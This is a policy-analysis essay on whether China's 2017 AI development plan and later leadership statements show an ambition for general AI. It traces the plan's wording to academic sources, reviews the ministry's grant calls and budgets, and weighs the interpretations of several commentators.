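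The general AI phrase has no exact match in these papers. The nearest wording is in the Chinese abstract by Zhuang and colleagues, who wrote that combining data-driven machine learning with human common sense and intuition could bring about AI that is explainable, more robust and "more general" (更通用的人工智能). "Data-driven" and "general" AI occur together in that sentence, as they do in Box 1. Removing the characters for "more" (更) and the linking particle (的) leaves 通用人工智能, the established term for general AI. Someone shortening the paper's ideas to fit a list could have turned a modest comparison into a term that now looks like a goal.

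But the same abstract also refers to strong AI "under more general conditions", so the topic could equally be a toned-down version of a bolder idea. Either way, the wording probably came from scientists in Pan's circle. The comparison can't show which of the two ideas the topic was based on.

The closest match in Pan's article to the plan's phrase about approaching or exceeding human intelligence is a statement about narrow AI in 2016. Writing about recognition, control, translation and prediction, Pan said that in some specialised fields AI "is currently comparable to or exceeds human levels". The plan applies similar words to learning and thinking, the two verbs it shares with Zheng and colleagues. Neither paper predicts that hybrid intelligence will match or surpass people in learning and thinking as such.

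The drafters may have accidentally made a stronger claim than either text by combining a comparison from one with verbs from the other. Or someone may have believed the stronger claim and written it deliberately. The second explanation is more plausible here than for the general AI topic, because this sentence sets an aim that isn't in the published papers.

Shared wording is not always a sign of borrowing. The plan describes brain-inspired intelligence as 蓄势待发, "ready to take off". In the Zhejiang Online interview, the reporter quotes Xi using the same four characters about a new technological and industrial revolution. This is a common set phrase, so the match is not evidence that Xi helped write the sentence on brain-inspired intelligence. A shared phrase is better evidence of borrowing when it is longer and more technical, which is why the list of intuitive reasoning, causal models and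 knowledge evolution is such good evidence that Zheng's ideas went into the plan.

The three frontier lines must have come from somewhere other than Pan's five. Brain-inspired and quantum computing were not on the committee's list, but they already had their own national programmes and supporters. Other scientists or agencies may have asked for them during the consultation, which would easily explain why the plan includes them, but that too is undocumented.

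### Earlier plans in China and the United States

The government had issued an AI plan only 14 months before, without the academicians' programme behind it. CSET's *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* is a translation of that document, from May 2016. It sets out nine projects:

- two on core technology and on shared data and computing platforms
- four on smart homes, vehicles, unmanned systems and security
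- three on smart terminals, wearable devices and robots

The goals for 2018 included a market on the scale of 100 billion yuan.

This earlier plan contains nothing about general AI or human-level ability. The English text includes the phrases "general purpose technologies" and "basic general purpose standards", but these refer to technologies and standards that many products share. The plan's most ambitious research is brain-inspired and involves building platforms to advance AI by simulating how a real brain's nervous system processes information.

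The same government issued the two documents in quick succession. Swarm intelligence, cross-media reasoning, hybrid-augmented intelligence, general AI and the human-level phrase appear only in the second, and the main known change in between is that the Academy of Engineering's scientists had joined the work. This supports the view that the scientists supplied the wording, but doesn't prove it, because the first document was a three-year industrial programme and would probably have left out long-term research whoever wrote it.

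The industrial planners also asked for computing clusters for "ultra-large-scale deep learning" and huge open collections of text, speech and images. Engineers later used resources of this kind to build general-purpose AI. In that respect, the industrial plan, which did not mention general AI, came about as close to the eventual method as the plan that did.

At the briefing, Li said the drafters had also studied foreign AI plans and the technical direction of large foreign companies. One obvious model was the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan, which the US National Science and Technology Council issued in October 2016. Tan told Chinese legislators two years later that this plan "contained an emphasis on researching general AI". If he was right, the US plan listed general AI as a subject for public research nine months before the Chinese plan did, and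 the leading country's example would have given the drafters a simple reason to include it too.

Tan's summary is a single sentence, and he used it to show that general AI was a serious subject, so "emphasis" may overstate how prominent the topic was. Even so, the American precedent weakens the argument based on the Chinese phrase. Few people would take a research topic in an American plan as proof that President Obama expected human-level machines, so it would be inconsistent to take a topic in a Chinese list as proof that Xi did.

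### What officials and advisers expected of general AI

The briefing contains the most direct official statement on how the 2017 plan relates to human-level AI. The television reporter had asked how the new generation differed from earlier AI, and whether AI simply meant robots. Li answered, then added without being asked that the new generation also had to be distinguished from what would come after it. He described three stages: weak AI, strong AI and super AI. Strong AI would come very close to human intelligence and would need breakthroughs in brain science. Li said it was widely believed internationally that this stage would not arrive until around 2050.

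This puts strong AI outside the plan and about 20 years after the plan's final date. Li said there were still limits to what AI could gain from brain science, so the new generation would rest on big data, with some mechanisms inspired by the brain. His colleague Qin Yong, who ran the ministry's department for high technology, added that even the new generation was at a very early stage.

Li's account of the stages does not come from Pan's AI 2.0 article. The ministry may have taken it from the academy's study or from foreign writing. Li could have used the account to present the plan as a step towards human-level machines, but did the opposite.

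Two things weaken Li's answer as evidence. He was speaking to the press, including foreign reporters, and may have wanted to sound modest. He also said a moment later that new-generation AI could exist "in a form close to human intelligence", which fits poorly with his claim that strong AI was decades away. He probably meant AI that works closely with people, since he went on to say that its main purpose was to improve people's own mental abilities, but the first half of that sentence could still be quoted as evidence of an AGI programme.

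Pan, who led the advisers, was more doubtful than the ministry. His 60-year forecast implies that machines will not surpass people in general intelligence until after 2076. He also thought society's demands influenced the field more than scientific curiosity did. This view and the changed goals he described for AI suggest that he saw AI 2.0 largely as a different aim from AGI.

Li Deyi sounded more excited. He said in the 2016 interview that AI would develop far beyond people's estimates and that the next 15 to 20 years would be the age of AI. His examples were intelligent robots and driverless cars. He evidently expected AI to transform whole industries and countries, but was thinking mainly of specialised machines.

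Tan gave the clearest statement of interest in general AI in a lecture to the standing committee of the national legislature in autumn 2018. In DigiChina's translation, he called all-around human-level intelligence "the grand ultimate goal of AI". He said that a truly complete AI system should be general, and that the leap from specialised to general AI was the inevitable trend of the next generation. He used "general AI", "strong AI" and "multi-domain intelligence" interchangeably, although a system can work in many domains without matching people in any of them.

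Tan also tried to lower expectations. He told the legislators that general AI was still in its starting phase and had "a long way to go". He said it was a common mistake to believe that AI was about to surpass people completely, and complained that many people thought general intelligence would come very quickly. He thought unrealistic goals had caused several past slumps in AI research, so planners should set reasonable goals in stages. Someone with these views could easily want a national plan to include research on general AI but set no target for it.

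Tan's examples of work on general AI were the American research plan, Google DeepMind and a laboratory that Microsoft had opened in July 2017. He did not include China's 2017 plan, although he discussed it elsewhere in the lecture and cited it under the next trend, hybrid intelligence. His audience of Chinese legislators would have been glad to hear that their government was already pursuing the inevitable next step. Tan knew the field and its politics well, so the omission suggests that he did not think of the plan as a general AI programme.

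He did say in his section on hybrid intelligence that one aim of research there was to build systems with the brain's way of processing information and "human-level intelligent behavior". This is close to the plan's sentence on hybrid intelligence and suggests that at least some Chinese scientists meant such wording literally.

The phrase "from specialized intelligence to general intelligence" is a heading in Tan's lecture and appears nowhere in the 2017 plan. Writers who describe the plan as announcing this move may have attributed to it an idea from the later lecture. That would be an easy mistake, because Tan discussed both the plan and the move in one speech, and DigiChina linked its translation of the lecture to its translation of the plan. Zhuang and colleagues had described the same move before Tan, early in 2017, so this language was available to the drafters, but the plan's account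 of AI's new stage does not use it.

Other advice from the same circle suggests modest expectations. The 2018 review by Wu, Yang, Lan and colleagues grew out of a meeting of 54 experts in December 2017 and ends with 19 research directions for the National Natural Science Foundation to support over the next five years. None of them mentions general AI, though one is to find a theoretical basis for computers to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that people cannot tell it from a person. The others include memory in neural networks, language understanding, quantum machine learning and the automation of steel and chemical plants.

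### What borrowed wording proves

Matching phrases can show where the plan's wording came from, but not whether the people who approved the plan believed it. When Li Meng said that AI would recombine human knowledge, he was repeating Pan, so his words reveal little about his own view. The members of the Standing Committee were further removed from the wording than Li. They passed a long text that hundreds of specialists had worked on, and nothing in the known record connects any member with the topic in Box 1.

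The borrowed wording does not show that China's leaders disbelieved in AGI either. Politicians rely on scientists for technical language, and a leader who badly wanted AGI would also have asked scientists to write the research agenda. The Jamestown Foundation could accept every match in the table and still argue that Xi and his colleagues knew what they were approving. But it would need evidence other than the wording, because the plan would contain the same phrases whether or not they knew.

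Additions and omissions are better evidence of the drafters' intentions than phrases they passed on, because somebody had to choose them. Li added a date of 2050 for strong AI to Pan's account, and that date counts against an AGI goal. The sentence on learning and thinking at or above the human level also goes beyond the published papers, which suggests that whoever wrote it was ambitious. An official could have written it, but a scientist is more likely because the surrounding terms closely follow Zheng's survey.

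The drafters left out both the "strong AI" that Zhuang and colleagues wrote about and Pan's forecast that general intelligence was more than 60 years off. They may have cut both for reasons of tone, since a government plan has little use for a speculative promise or a prediction of failure.

Xi's contribution is easier to interpret because a named official publicly attributed it to him. He thought AI would change society and the world, and he wanted China to develop it early. Someone who expected AGI could have written that, but so could someone thinking of robots, factories and driverless cars, the subjects Xi had talked about.

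## Which research the plan's money paid for

Grants are better evidence than wording of how seriously the government took general AI, because a ministry with a limited budget has to choose which research to pay for, while an official can easily copy a phrase from a scientific paper. But the grants mainly show how seriously the science ministry took it, since that ministry chose the topics.

The plan arranges state-funded AI research as "1+N". The "1" is the major project, which was to focus on basic theory and on technologies that many applications share. The "N" covers AI work in other programmes, including those on chips, brain science, quantum computing, robotics and big data, as well as grants from the National Natural Science Foundation. General AI was a topic in basic theory, so the major project is the first place to look for research on it.

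### How a line in the plan becomes a grant

The ministry spends the project's money through calls for proposals. For each call it publishes a guide that divides a few broad directions into numbered tasks and gives the total central government money it expects to spend. Each task has a description of the research and, from 2020 on, usually a list of results that a project must deliver to pass. In 2018 applicants had to propose these results themselves.

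Universities, institutes and companies then apply, often in teams of up to ten organisations. In a notice to applicants, the science ministry (2021) asked for an outline of about 3,000 characters, followed later by a full application. Each project had to cover every pass mark of its task. If the two best proposals scored about the same and took clearly different technical approaches, the ministry could fund both for a first stage and then decide how to continue.

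For most tasks outside basic theory, applicants had to bring at least one or two yuan of their own for every yuan from the central government. Theory projects needed no matching money, so the ministry evidently did not expect companies to pay for them.

A guide shows what the ministry offered to fund, with budgets estimated in advance, but not who won the money or what they did with it.

### The calls of 2018 to 2022

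The central government offered a total of 2.436 billion yuan through the guides for 2018, 2020, 2021 and 2022. No guide for 2019 appears to be public.

| Call | Central funds (yuan) | Tasks | Of these, basic theory | Closest to the "general AI" topic | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 870 million | 16 | 7 | New neural network models | None |
| 2020 | 560 million | 22 | 5 | A "general language model" and a general test of cognition | None of a stated size |
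| 2021 | 534 million | 21 | 3 | Continual learning and causal reasoning | Only chips and systems for large-scale training |
| 2022 | 472 million | 16 | 2 | Theory for "more general" AI | Models with over 100 billion parameters |

The guide closest in time to the plan is the science ministry's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南*. None of its 16 tasks is called "general AI mathematical models" or anything similar. The nearest is the first, on new-generation neural network models, which draws on the mathematics of machine learning and aims to help neural networks solve a wider range of real problems and solve them better. A team interested in general AI could have applied under it, as could a team with a narrower aim, such as getting a network to learn from fewer labelled pictures.

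Other topics from the same item in Box 1 had clearer successors. Decision-making with incomplete information became a separate theory task in 2018. Getting from data to knowledge became a task on "knowledge engines" for specialist fields, which had to answer questions as well as experts or trained staff do. In 2020 the ministry added a task on understanding language. Only the general AI topic had no clear successor, and its absence is more significant because the other topics had them.

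The 2018 guide may have come close to including general intelligence as a goal. In a consultation draft, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南征求意见稿*, the task on incomplete information was to produce a "task-oriented general intelligence base model" (任务导向的通用智能基础模型), and another task aimed at "general" perceptual intelligence. The first task joins two neighbouring topics from Box 1. The ministry kept both tasks in the final guide but removed the word "general" from their goals.

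It gave no reason. Perhaps reviewers thought the goals too vague for projects lasting three to five years. They did keep some ambitious language. In a task on reasoning across text, images and sound, they left in a step from "directed" to "general" reasoning and added the word "human-like". Still, officials could have funded general intelligence by name within about a year of the plan, and they did not.

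### A model with a million neurons

The first task in the 2020 call shows how far the pass marks were from general intelligence, even in a field that many Chinese researchers see as a route to it. In the draft, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, researchers were to study detailed recordings from large areas of the cerebral cortex, work out how its circuits operate, and design artificial neural networks that borrow from them. A project had to deliver:

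- a model that can learn and remember, with at least about a million neurons
- the ability to correct itself and to transfer what it has learned, with performance in noisy conditions improved by an order of magnitude
- methods that need about a tenth of the usual labelled data for the same performance
- some explanation of the model's results
- public data, models and code

A honeybee has about a million neurons and a person about 86 billion. Zhejiang University's brain-inspired computer already simulated far more neurons that year than the size requirement called for. The requirements on noise and labelled data were more demanding, but they measure improvement over existing networks, so a program that only recognises road signs in fog could meet them. No requirement specifies how many different tasks the model must be able to do.

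The million-neuron figure was a proposal. The science ministry's final guide, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*, requires only that the model be "large-scale" and omits the recordings from the cortex. The ministry planned to fund up to four projects on the model, each with no more than two organisations.

The second task in the final guide includes a test of breadth. It concerns spiking neural networks, whose artificial neurons send brief pulses as nerve cells do, and it required one model to handle at least five learning, memory and decision tasks. Five is undemanding, but the draft set no minimum. In the third task, on cognitive computing, the ministry asked for a "general" method of testing cognition and an internationally influential system for rating it. The plan itself had no such test, and the ministry's request is the best evidence for an AGI programme in the 2018 and 2020 calls.

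The fourth theory task was to develop a "general language model" (通用语言模型) as a basic tool for further research. Teams had to propose at least five tasks in analysing and writing text, and reach a level of cognition comparable to people's. The ministry expected them to work from knowledge graphs and set no size for the model or the data, so the task differed from building a model like ChatGPT. "General" here meant that many applications could use the model. Elsewhere in the same guide, the ministry applied the word to the inspection of factory goods.

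Most of the 22 tasks were practical, including translating between Chinese and languages such as Kazakh and Thai, marking handwritten exams, planning factory work and reading tumour scans. The customer service task required teams to devise a Turing test and pass it in at least three fields, so human-like performance could be required even of a narrow product.

### From continual learning to foundation models

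The science ministry's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2021年度项目申报指南* (2021) came out in July, a year after GPT-3. It had no task on general AI or on building a large language model, but two of its three theory tasks bear on generality. One was on causal reasoning, partly to help models generalize, and the other was on continual learning, which is missing from Box 1. The third was on complex dynamic systems.

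The remaining 18 tasks covered hardware, software and applications. Teams could apply to build a chip for training large neural networks, software for designing circuits, virtual child patients for rural doctors to practise on, or a robot that disinfects chicken sheds. The ministry also wanted automated interviews for tracing Covid-19 infections. For the two farming tasks, applicants had to raise at least four times what the central government paid.

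General AI finally appears in the science ministry's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南*, dated 12 August 2022. Its first task called for basic theory, algorithms and chips for "more general artificial intelligence" (更为通用的人工智能). The ministry set aside 40 million yuan, about $6 million, for up to eight projects led by young scientists. That is 8% of the year's budget and less than 2% of the combined budget of the four calls. These figures are upper limits on the spending for general AI, because applicants could choose only part of the topic, such as the chips.

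This is the closest match to the 2017 topic in any of the four calls, and it came five years after the plan. The phrase "more general" recalls the paper by Zhuang and colleagues, and it does not commit anyone to reaching human-level AI. ChatGPT cannot have prompted the wording, because the same words appear in a draft from May 2022, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南建议（征求意见稿）* (2022), six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. GPT-3 and the Chinese models that followed it are more likely influences.

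The same call included the project's first task on foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. Teams had to support the training of models with more than 100 billion parameters on a thousand machines with Chinese chips, and to match the world's best on recognised tests. The ministry planned up to eight one-year projects, with more money for those that did well in a common evaluation. It wanted the models to be more general and to have "broad" cognitive ability. The ministry was therefore deliberately funding breadth in 2022, after American and Chinese laboratories had already shown that large models could achieve it.

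The next public call is for 2025, when the major project had a slightly different official name. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Science and Technology's *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025) covers who may apply and the deadline, but not topics or funding amounts. Another call followed in June 2026, and on 27 November the project's office opened the first one for 2027. It is now hard for outsiders to tell what the project funds. The ministry marked its 2022 guide as visible only to registered users, and the latest notice is for "open" projects, which suggests that the office may assign others without a public call.

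The exact term 通用人工智能 (general artificial intelligence) appeared in a national competition in 2023, run by a different ministry. The industry ministry's *关于组织开展2023年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2023) listed it as one of four fields, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. ChinaTalk notes that the projects aimed for data centres with just 1,024 graphics processors by 2025.

### What two other ministries kept

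The industry ministry's action plan for 2018–2020, in DigiChina's translation, carries forward the products, chips and smart factories of the 2017 plan. None of its four main tasks is basic theory. Its targets are figures that a company could test:

- speech recognition that is 96% accurate on average in Chinese
- face recognition that is right more than 90% of the time in complex scenes
- more than 85% accuracy in translation between Chinese and English
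- a chip for data centres that performs 128 trillion calculations a second

An industry ministry had little reason to include research on general AI, so the omission is weak evidence. The omission does show which parts of the plan officials thought they could deliver by 2020.

The education ministry had more reason to mention general AI, because universities do much of the basic research. The Ministry of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education* (2018) repeats all eight research lines and the hope of a "paradigm shift" in AI. It also calls for models with strong generalization, and adds "transfer" to the phrase. But its passages on research name the lines without the topics under them, which leaves out general AI. They also drop the words about approaching or exceeding human intelligence, although hybrid intelligence appears several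 times. The action plan adds university courses, textbooks and AI schools.

This ministry copied a good deal from the State Council. If officials in 2018 had seen general AI as one of the plan's main messages, the ministry would probably have copied that too.

### How small the major project was

In ChinaTalk's staged debate, the sceptic says that China spent only $300 million on its "AI megaproject", which funded "dozens of small research projects" and no giant computing cluster. The four calls total about $360 million at the exchange rates of the time, and the first three total about $295 million. ChinaTalk does not explain its figure, but it may have left out the 2022 call. The claim is roughly right for central government money in the open calls up to 2022.

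This figure underestimates total spending, because matching funds must have raised the total considerably and later funding calls have added to it. But the matching money went to technology, chips and applications, so it does not increase the share for theory.

"Dozens" is also accurate, and may be an understatement. The ministry capped the number of projects for each task. If it funded at least one per task, the four calls paid for between 75 and about 200 projects, at an average of 12 to 32 million yuan each. Those are good grants for a university laboratory, but many had to last three to five years and cover several organisations. ChinaTalk reports that Alibaba planned in 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan on computing over three years. At that rate, the company would spend in about a week as much as all four calls combined.

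### Whether small grants can hide a large ambition

Someone who believes China was pursuing AGI could answer that small grants suit early research. Nobody in 2018 knew how to build general AI, so a giant cluster would have been a poor use of money. Eight researchers wrote the paper that introduced the Transformer. This is a good reply to ChinaTalk's point about the size of the grants, which shows little about intent by itself. It explains less well why the ministry removed the word "general" from two goals in 2018, because the ministry could have kept the word without spending more.

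The ministry paid for research that would help to build general AI. By 2021 its calls included causal reasoning, continual learning, common sense and brain-inspired networks. But each had other uses, and the stated goals were mostly about those. Wang Zhigang, the vice minister, told Xinhua in an interview about the plan that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and much else. Catching up is a simpler motive for the funding, since a country in that position would pay for the same research whether or not it wanted general AI.

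Some of the relevant money came through the existing programmes that the plan calls the "N". For one of these, on cloud computing and big data, the science ministry's *“云计算和大数据”重点专项2018年度项目申报指南* (2017) offered 625 million yuan for 2018, more than the major project offered in any later call. One of the programme's four directions combines big-data analysis with "human-like intelligence" (类人智能). However, the programme began in 2016, so the 2017 plan cannot have been the reason for it.

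The National Natural Science Foundation of China supports the kind of theory that might lead to general AI. Its *Notice on the Release of the "Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects"* (2023) invited work on "explainable and generalizable" methods, with medicine, physics and mathematics among the main uses. By 2025 the programme also covered large generative models and brain-inspired models, according to CSET's translation of the *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program*. Some grants were very small. A special programme on generative AI offered six grants of 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) each, for one year from March 2024.

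Military funding for general AI is the hardest kind to rule out. The plan calls for sharing AI between civilian and military users, and one task in the 2018 call was for unmanned platforms on land, at sea, in the air and in space. China does not publish budgets for military AI research, and a classified programme on general AI would not appear in the science ministry's public guides.

Provinces and cities also spent their own money, and more of that spending is visible. Guangdong's 2019 application guide, *广东省重点领域研发计划2019年度“新一代人工智能”重大科技专项申报指南*, used the national project's name for work on processors and cooperating robots, and required teams to use the results in the province. Local governments took up the term "general AI" later. In *关于发布2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知* (2025), Shanghai's science commission offered one-year grants of 500,000 yuan for topics such as robots that teach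 themselves new skills.

Shanghai's economy and informatization commission (2025) listed swarm intelligence and brain-inspired intelligence among the priorities of "new-generation general AI". Both were already research lines in 2017, but the State Council did not put either under that heading then. By the 2025 classification, Beijing had been funding "general AI" all along.

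## What later leadership statements show about the 2017 wording

The first known use of "general AI" by China's top leadership is in a Politburo readout from April 2023, almost six years after the 2017 plan. Xi chaired two Politburo sessions devoted to AI, in October 2018 and April 2025, and neither readout contains the term. The term reappeared in March 2026 in the 15th Five-Year Plan, the main guide to national policy until 2030.

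| Text | "General AI" | Position | Link to the 2017 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study session, October 2018 | Absent | None | Xi repeats several passages without naming the plan |
| Politburo readout, April 2023 | Present | One sentence in a passage on industry, at a meeting on the economy | None in the sentence |
| Study session, April 2025 | Absent | None | A vague mention of "top-level design" |
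| Five-year plan, March 2026 | Present | Second half of a sentence on AI technologies | None in the sentence |

### What Xi took from the plan in 2018

At a study session, an expert lectures the Politburo on one subject and Xi then gives a speech. The scholar Yiyi Lu, quoted by DigiChina, says one purpose of these meetings is to send signals to lower officials. The session on 31 October 2018, 15 months after the plan, was a natural occasion for Xi to pick out the parts he cared about.

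Much of Xi's speech comes from the State Council's plan. Xi attributed AI's rapid progress to the mobile internet, big data, supercomputing, sensor networks and brain science, then named five new features, from deep learning to autonomous operation. Both lists appear in the same order in the first paragraph of the plan's opening assessment. He also used the wording of the plan's first principle when he called for "transformative and disruptive breakthroughs" in theories, methods, tools and systems.

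Whoever drafted the speech therefore knew the plan well and used its broad statements, but left out both general AI and the aim of approaching or exceeding human intelligence. This omission is more informative than most because the drafter was copying from a document that contains both. But a speech to the Politburo would not normally cover research topics, and Xi also left out quantum computing and cross-media perception. The omission suggests that general AI was not one of the messages the leadership took from the plan, though it doesn't show what Xi thought of the idea.

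The lecturer was Gao Wen, a Peking University professor who sat on the committee of experts advising on the plan. The readout gives no details of his lecture, so he may well have discussed general AI. Tan Tieniu discussed it before the national legislature's standing committee that autumn, in the lecture DigiChina translated.

### One sentence in April 2023

On 28 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo met to discuss the economy. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* describes the readout as the first from a Politburo meeting to promote general AI. In its one sentence on the subject, the Politburo asked officials to attach importance to developing general AI, build an "innovation ecosystem" and guard against risks. The sentence appears in a passage on industry and technology that also covers the modern industrial system,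 self-reliance in science and the country's lead in electric vehicles, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance*.

Chan at one point mistakenly calls this April 2023 meeting a study session on AI, which makes the Politburo's interest look greater than the record shows. It was an economic meeting at which the leaders devoted one sentence to general AI, and nobody outside knows how long they discussed it. A translator's note in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) confirms that the 2018 study session was the only one on AI before 2025.

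English-language media read the sentence as being about AGI. South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* described AGI as "a more powerful version of current AI technologies" and linked the leaders' concern to ChatGPT. The ChinaTalk newsletter asked whether Xi was a "doomer", someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. But the Politburo did not specify the risks, and the Chinese government, which censors the internet, had reason to worry about chatbots even if it did not expect more powerful AI.

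Officials who had to act on the sentence mostly took it to be about large models. Within weeks, Beijing's city government issued measures on general AI, and Heide's summary of them is largely about computing power, training data and better algorithms for companies building such models. In June 2023 Wu Zhaohui, by then a vice minister of science and technology, spoke of the "opportunities and challenges" that the development of general AI was bringing, according to CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development* (2023). He seems to have meant something already under way. But Beijing's measures also supported research on other routes to general AI and on "intent alignment", which was then mainly a concern of laboratories trying to build AGI.

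### The explanation in *People's Daily*

A couple of months after the meeting, *People's Daily* published an article titled "Focusing on General AI Development" (Chan's translation), which repeats the Politburo's wording. Sceptics rely heavily on this article. In ChinaTalk's staged debate, the sceptic argues that Party media often clarify big announcements, and that this clarification was about systems that can do several tasks, not AI that could "outthink humans". Chan also takes the article to mean general as opposed to specialised AI.

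The passage Chan quotes does begin with that contrast. The *People's Daily* writer explained that specialised AI uses a particular set of algorithms to complete a specific task. But the next sentence also calls general AI "strong AI" (强人工智能) and describes it as able to draw inferences "like a person" (像人一样). Two set phrases follow, meaning roughly to infer three things from one and to grasp a new subject by analogy with a familiar one. The writer's example is a system that combines text, images and speech and, when it meets a new task, recalls related experience and solves the problem creatively.

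The writer is describing much more than software with many uses. The explanation uses the name "strong AI" and makes a comparison with people, while the topic in the 2017 plan does neither. The sceptics are right that the writer contrasted general with narrow AI, but they omit the half of the explanation that counts against their view.

Still, the passage does not fully describe AGI. Its two set phrases, ordinarily used to praise a quick pupil, describe how a system learns rather than how much it can do. Large models could already do part of what the example describes. ChinaTalk also reports that the article put general AI in its "early stages". This could mean that existing models were the first examples of general AI, in which case "strong AI" was probably a loose label for them, or that research on human-level machines was only starting. The article gives no date for human-level AI and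 does not present it as a race.

ChinaTalk's sceptic also argues that the Chinese term need not mean "superintelligence", AI far beyond human ability. That is true, but the dispute is about AGI, which on the usual definition only has to match human ability, so an article can be about AGI without predicting superintelligence.

*Economic Daily*, another official newspaper, defined general AI as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", according to Heide. This definition doesn't mention people. Journalists or outside contributors wrote these explanations, and their differences suggest that the Politburo had not issued a fixed definition. Another 2023 report in the South China Morning Post describes a *People's Daily* article, possibly the same one, that listed office work, drug development, remote sensing and weather forecasting as areas where China could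 benefit from AI. Those uses are compatible with either meaning.

Even if the *People's Daily* equation applied to the plan, it would not turn the 2017 topic into a goal for 2030. Li Meng put strong AI at around 2050, so the drafters would have been asking for early mathematical work on something expected two decades after the plan's last target date.

### Silence in 2025 and a half-sentence in 2026

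The Politburo returned to AI in a study session on 25 April 2025. The readout is about self-reliance and applications. Xi called for breakthroughs in basic theory, high-end chips and basic software, wider use of AI in industry, and systems to monitor the technology and warn of risks. He did not mention general AI.

Xi also did not mention the 2017 plan. The closest he came was saying that the Party had "completed top-level design" in recent years, in CSET's translation. The Chinese readout uses the verb 完善, which more often means "improve," so he was probably referring to a series of policies. The Chinese text also has a sentence, missing from the English, in which Xi admits that China still has weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies. The 2017 plan lists the same weaknesses, and this connects the two texts more directly than anything about general AI.

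The lecturer this time was Zheng Nanning, whose survey supplied much of the plan's language on hybrid intelligence. Helen Toner of CSET, writing in DigiChina's forum on the session, thought the choice of an older specialist in computer vision showed little interest in the newest kinds of AI. That inference is reasonable, but Zheng had also written at length about machines that reason like people. The readout doesn't mention whether he raised the subject with the Politburo.

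The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI in its main text. The sentence, quoted in Chinese in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, encourages innovation in multimodal AI, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, and calls for exploring development paths for general AI (探索通用人工智能发展路径). A commenter there pointed out that five-year plans set priorities that usually count towards the promotion of provincial leaders, and so commit resources in a way the 2017 document didn't. However, "exploring" is no stronger than the 2017 plan's call for scientists to "research" the subject, and the 2026 plan covers general AI in half of one sentence, though it mentions AI 52 times.

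Specialists in DigiChina's forum on the five-year plan disagree about that half-sentence. Johanna Costigan, an independent writer, translates the term as "general-purpose AI" and notes that the government's work report for 2026 left it out. She concludes that Beijing considers it worth pursuing over several years but not urgent. Paul Triolo calls it AGI without discussing the choice. The word "paths" slightly favours Triolo's reading, because companies already sell general-purpose models and a government would hardly need to explore how to reach them. But the Chinese wording can also mean ways of developing something that already exists, so both readings are possible.

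### Johnson's case for one continuous line

In his Jamestown Foundation article, Matthew Johnson sees a steady progression from the 2017 plan to 2025. In his account, Xi's 2018 speech put the plan into operation, local governments adopted the term "general AI" from 2020, and by 2025 the leadership had tied AGI to national modernisation.

Johnson's argument depends on the claim that the plan defines new-generation AI to include general AI, but the plan contains no such definition. If it did, Xi's mentions of "new-generation AI" in 2018 and 2025 would also refer to general AI. Johnson reads the 2025 speech this way, as following a Party vocabulary "first codified in 2017". When Xi described new-generation AI in 2018, he used the plan's five features, and general ability was not one of them.

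Johnson's remark that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short" of naming general AI contradicts his own quotation from Box 1, unless he meant that no policy goal used the term. That narrower claim would be correct, but it would mean that the plan listed general AI only as a subject for study.

Johnson argues that Xi's emphasis in 2018 on theory, interdisciplinary work and control of key technologies "presupposed AGI ambitions". Xi had urged scientists to enter the "no man's land" at the frontier of AI. A leader who wanted AGI could have said this, but so could one who wanted a new kind of chip or wanted Chinese scientists to stop following American ones. An argument that treats every call for original research as a sign of AGI ambitions can't be disproved, so it is little evidence of what Xi wanted.

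Johnson leaves out the April 2023 readout, the one text in which the Politburo used the term general AI. He calls the 2025 study session Xi's "next major intervention" after 2018. Including the 2023 readout would have helped his claim that the leadership took up general AI, but it would have weakened the idea of steady progress, because Xi did not repeat the term at the 2025 session, which was entirely about AI. Johnson interprets that session as a "tacit endorsement" of AGI, largely because it followed the success of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

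Johnson says the State Council's "AI+" policy of August 2025 made AGI a benchmark of modernisation. Chan notes that the policy, which covers AI agents, scientific models and the use of AI throughout the economy, makes no direct reference to AGI. Johnson uses phrases such as "AGI-adjacent capabilities" and "applied AGI", which let him count almost any use of a large model as AGI-related.

Johnson is more convincing when he argues that an interest in applications doesn't rule out an interest in AGI. Xi asked for both basic research and practical uses in each speech. Johnson's forecast has also held up fairly well. General AI appeared in a five-year plan five months after his article, as one would expect if it were moving towards official policy. This supports his account of where policy was heading in 2025, but his account of 2017 could still be wrong.

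### How far the sceptics' case reaches

Chan's description of the 2017 phrase as a passing mention is accurate. It doesn't depend on the translation either, since he renders the topic as "data-driven AGI mathematical models and theories" and still finds it marginal. Most of his article is about whether Beijing is racing to AGI now. He discusses the government's actions on chips, computing power and open models, and also gives reasons why Beijing might not be racing. Many people in China doubt that current methods will lead to AGI, and they don't assume the first country to build it wins everything. At a conference in January 2026, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, argued that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical path once someone has shown it works.

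These reasons explain a lack of hurry better than a lack of interest. A leader who expected to catch up quickly could want AGI very much and still see no point in racing for it. ChinaTalk's verdict for the sceptic has the same limit. It finds no clear evidence that senior policymakers believe in short timelines, and it counts as believers only people who expect AI to surpass humans in nearly every field within years, not decades. Li Meng would not have counted as a believer in 2017, although he evidently thought strong AI was coming.

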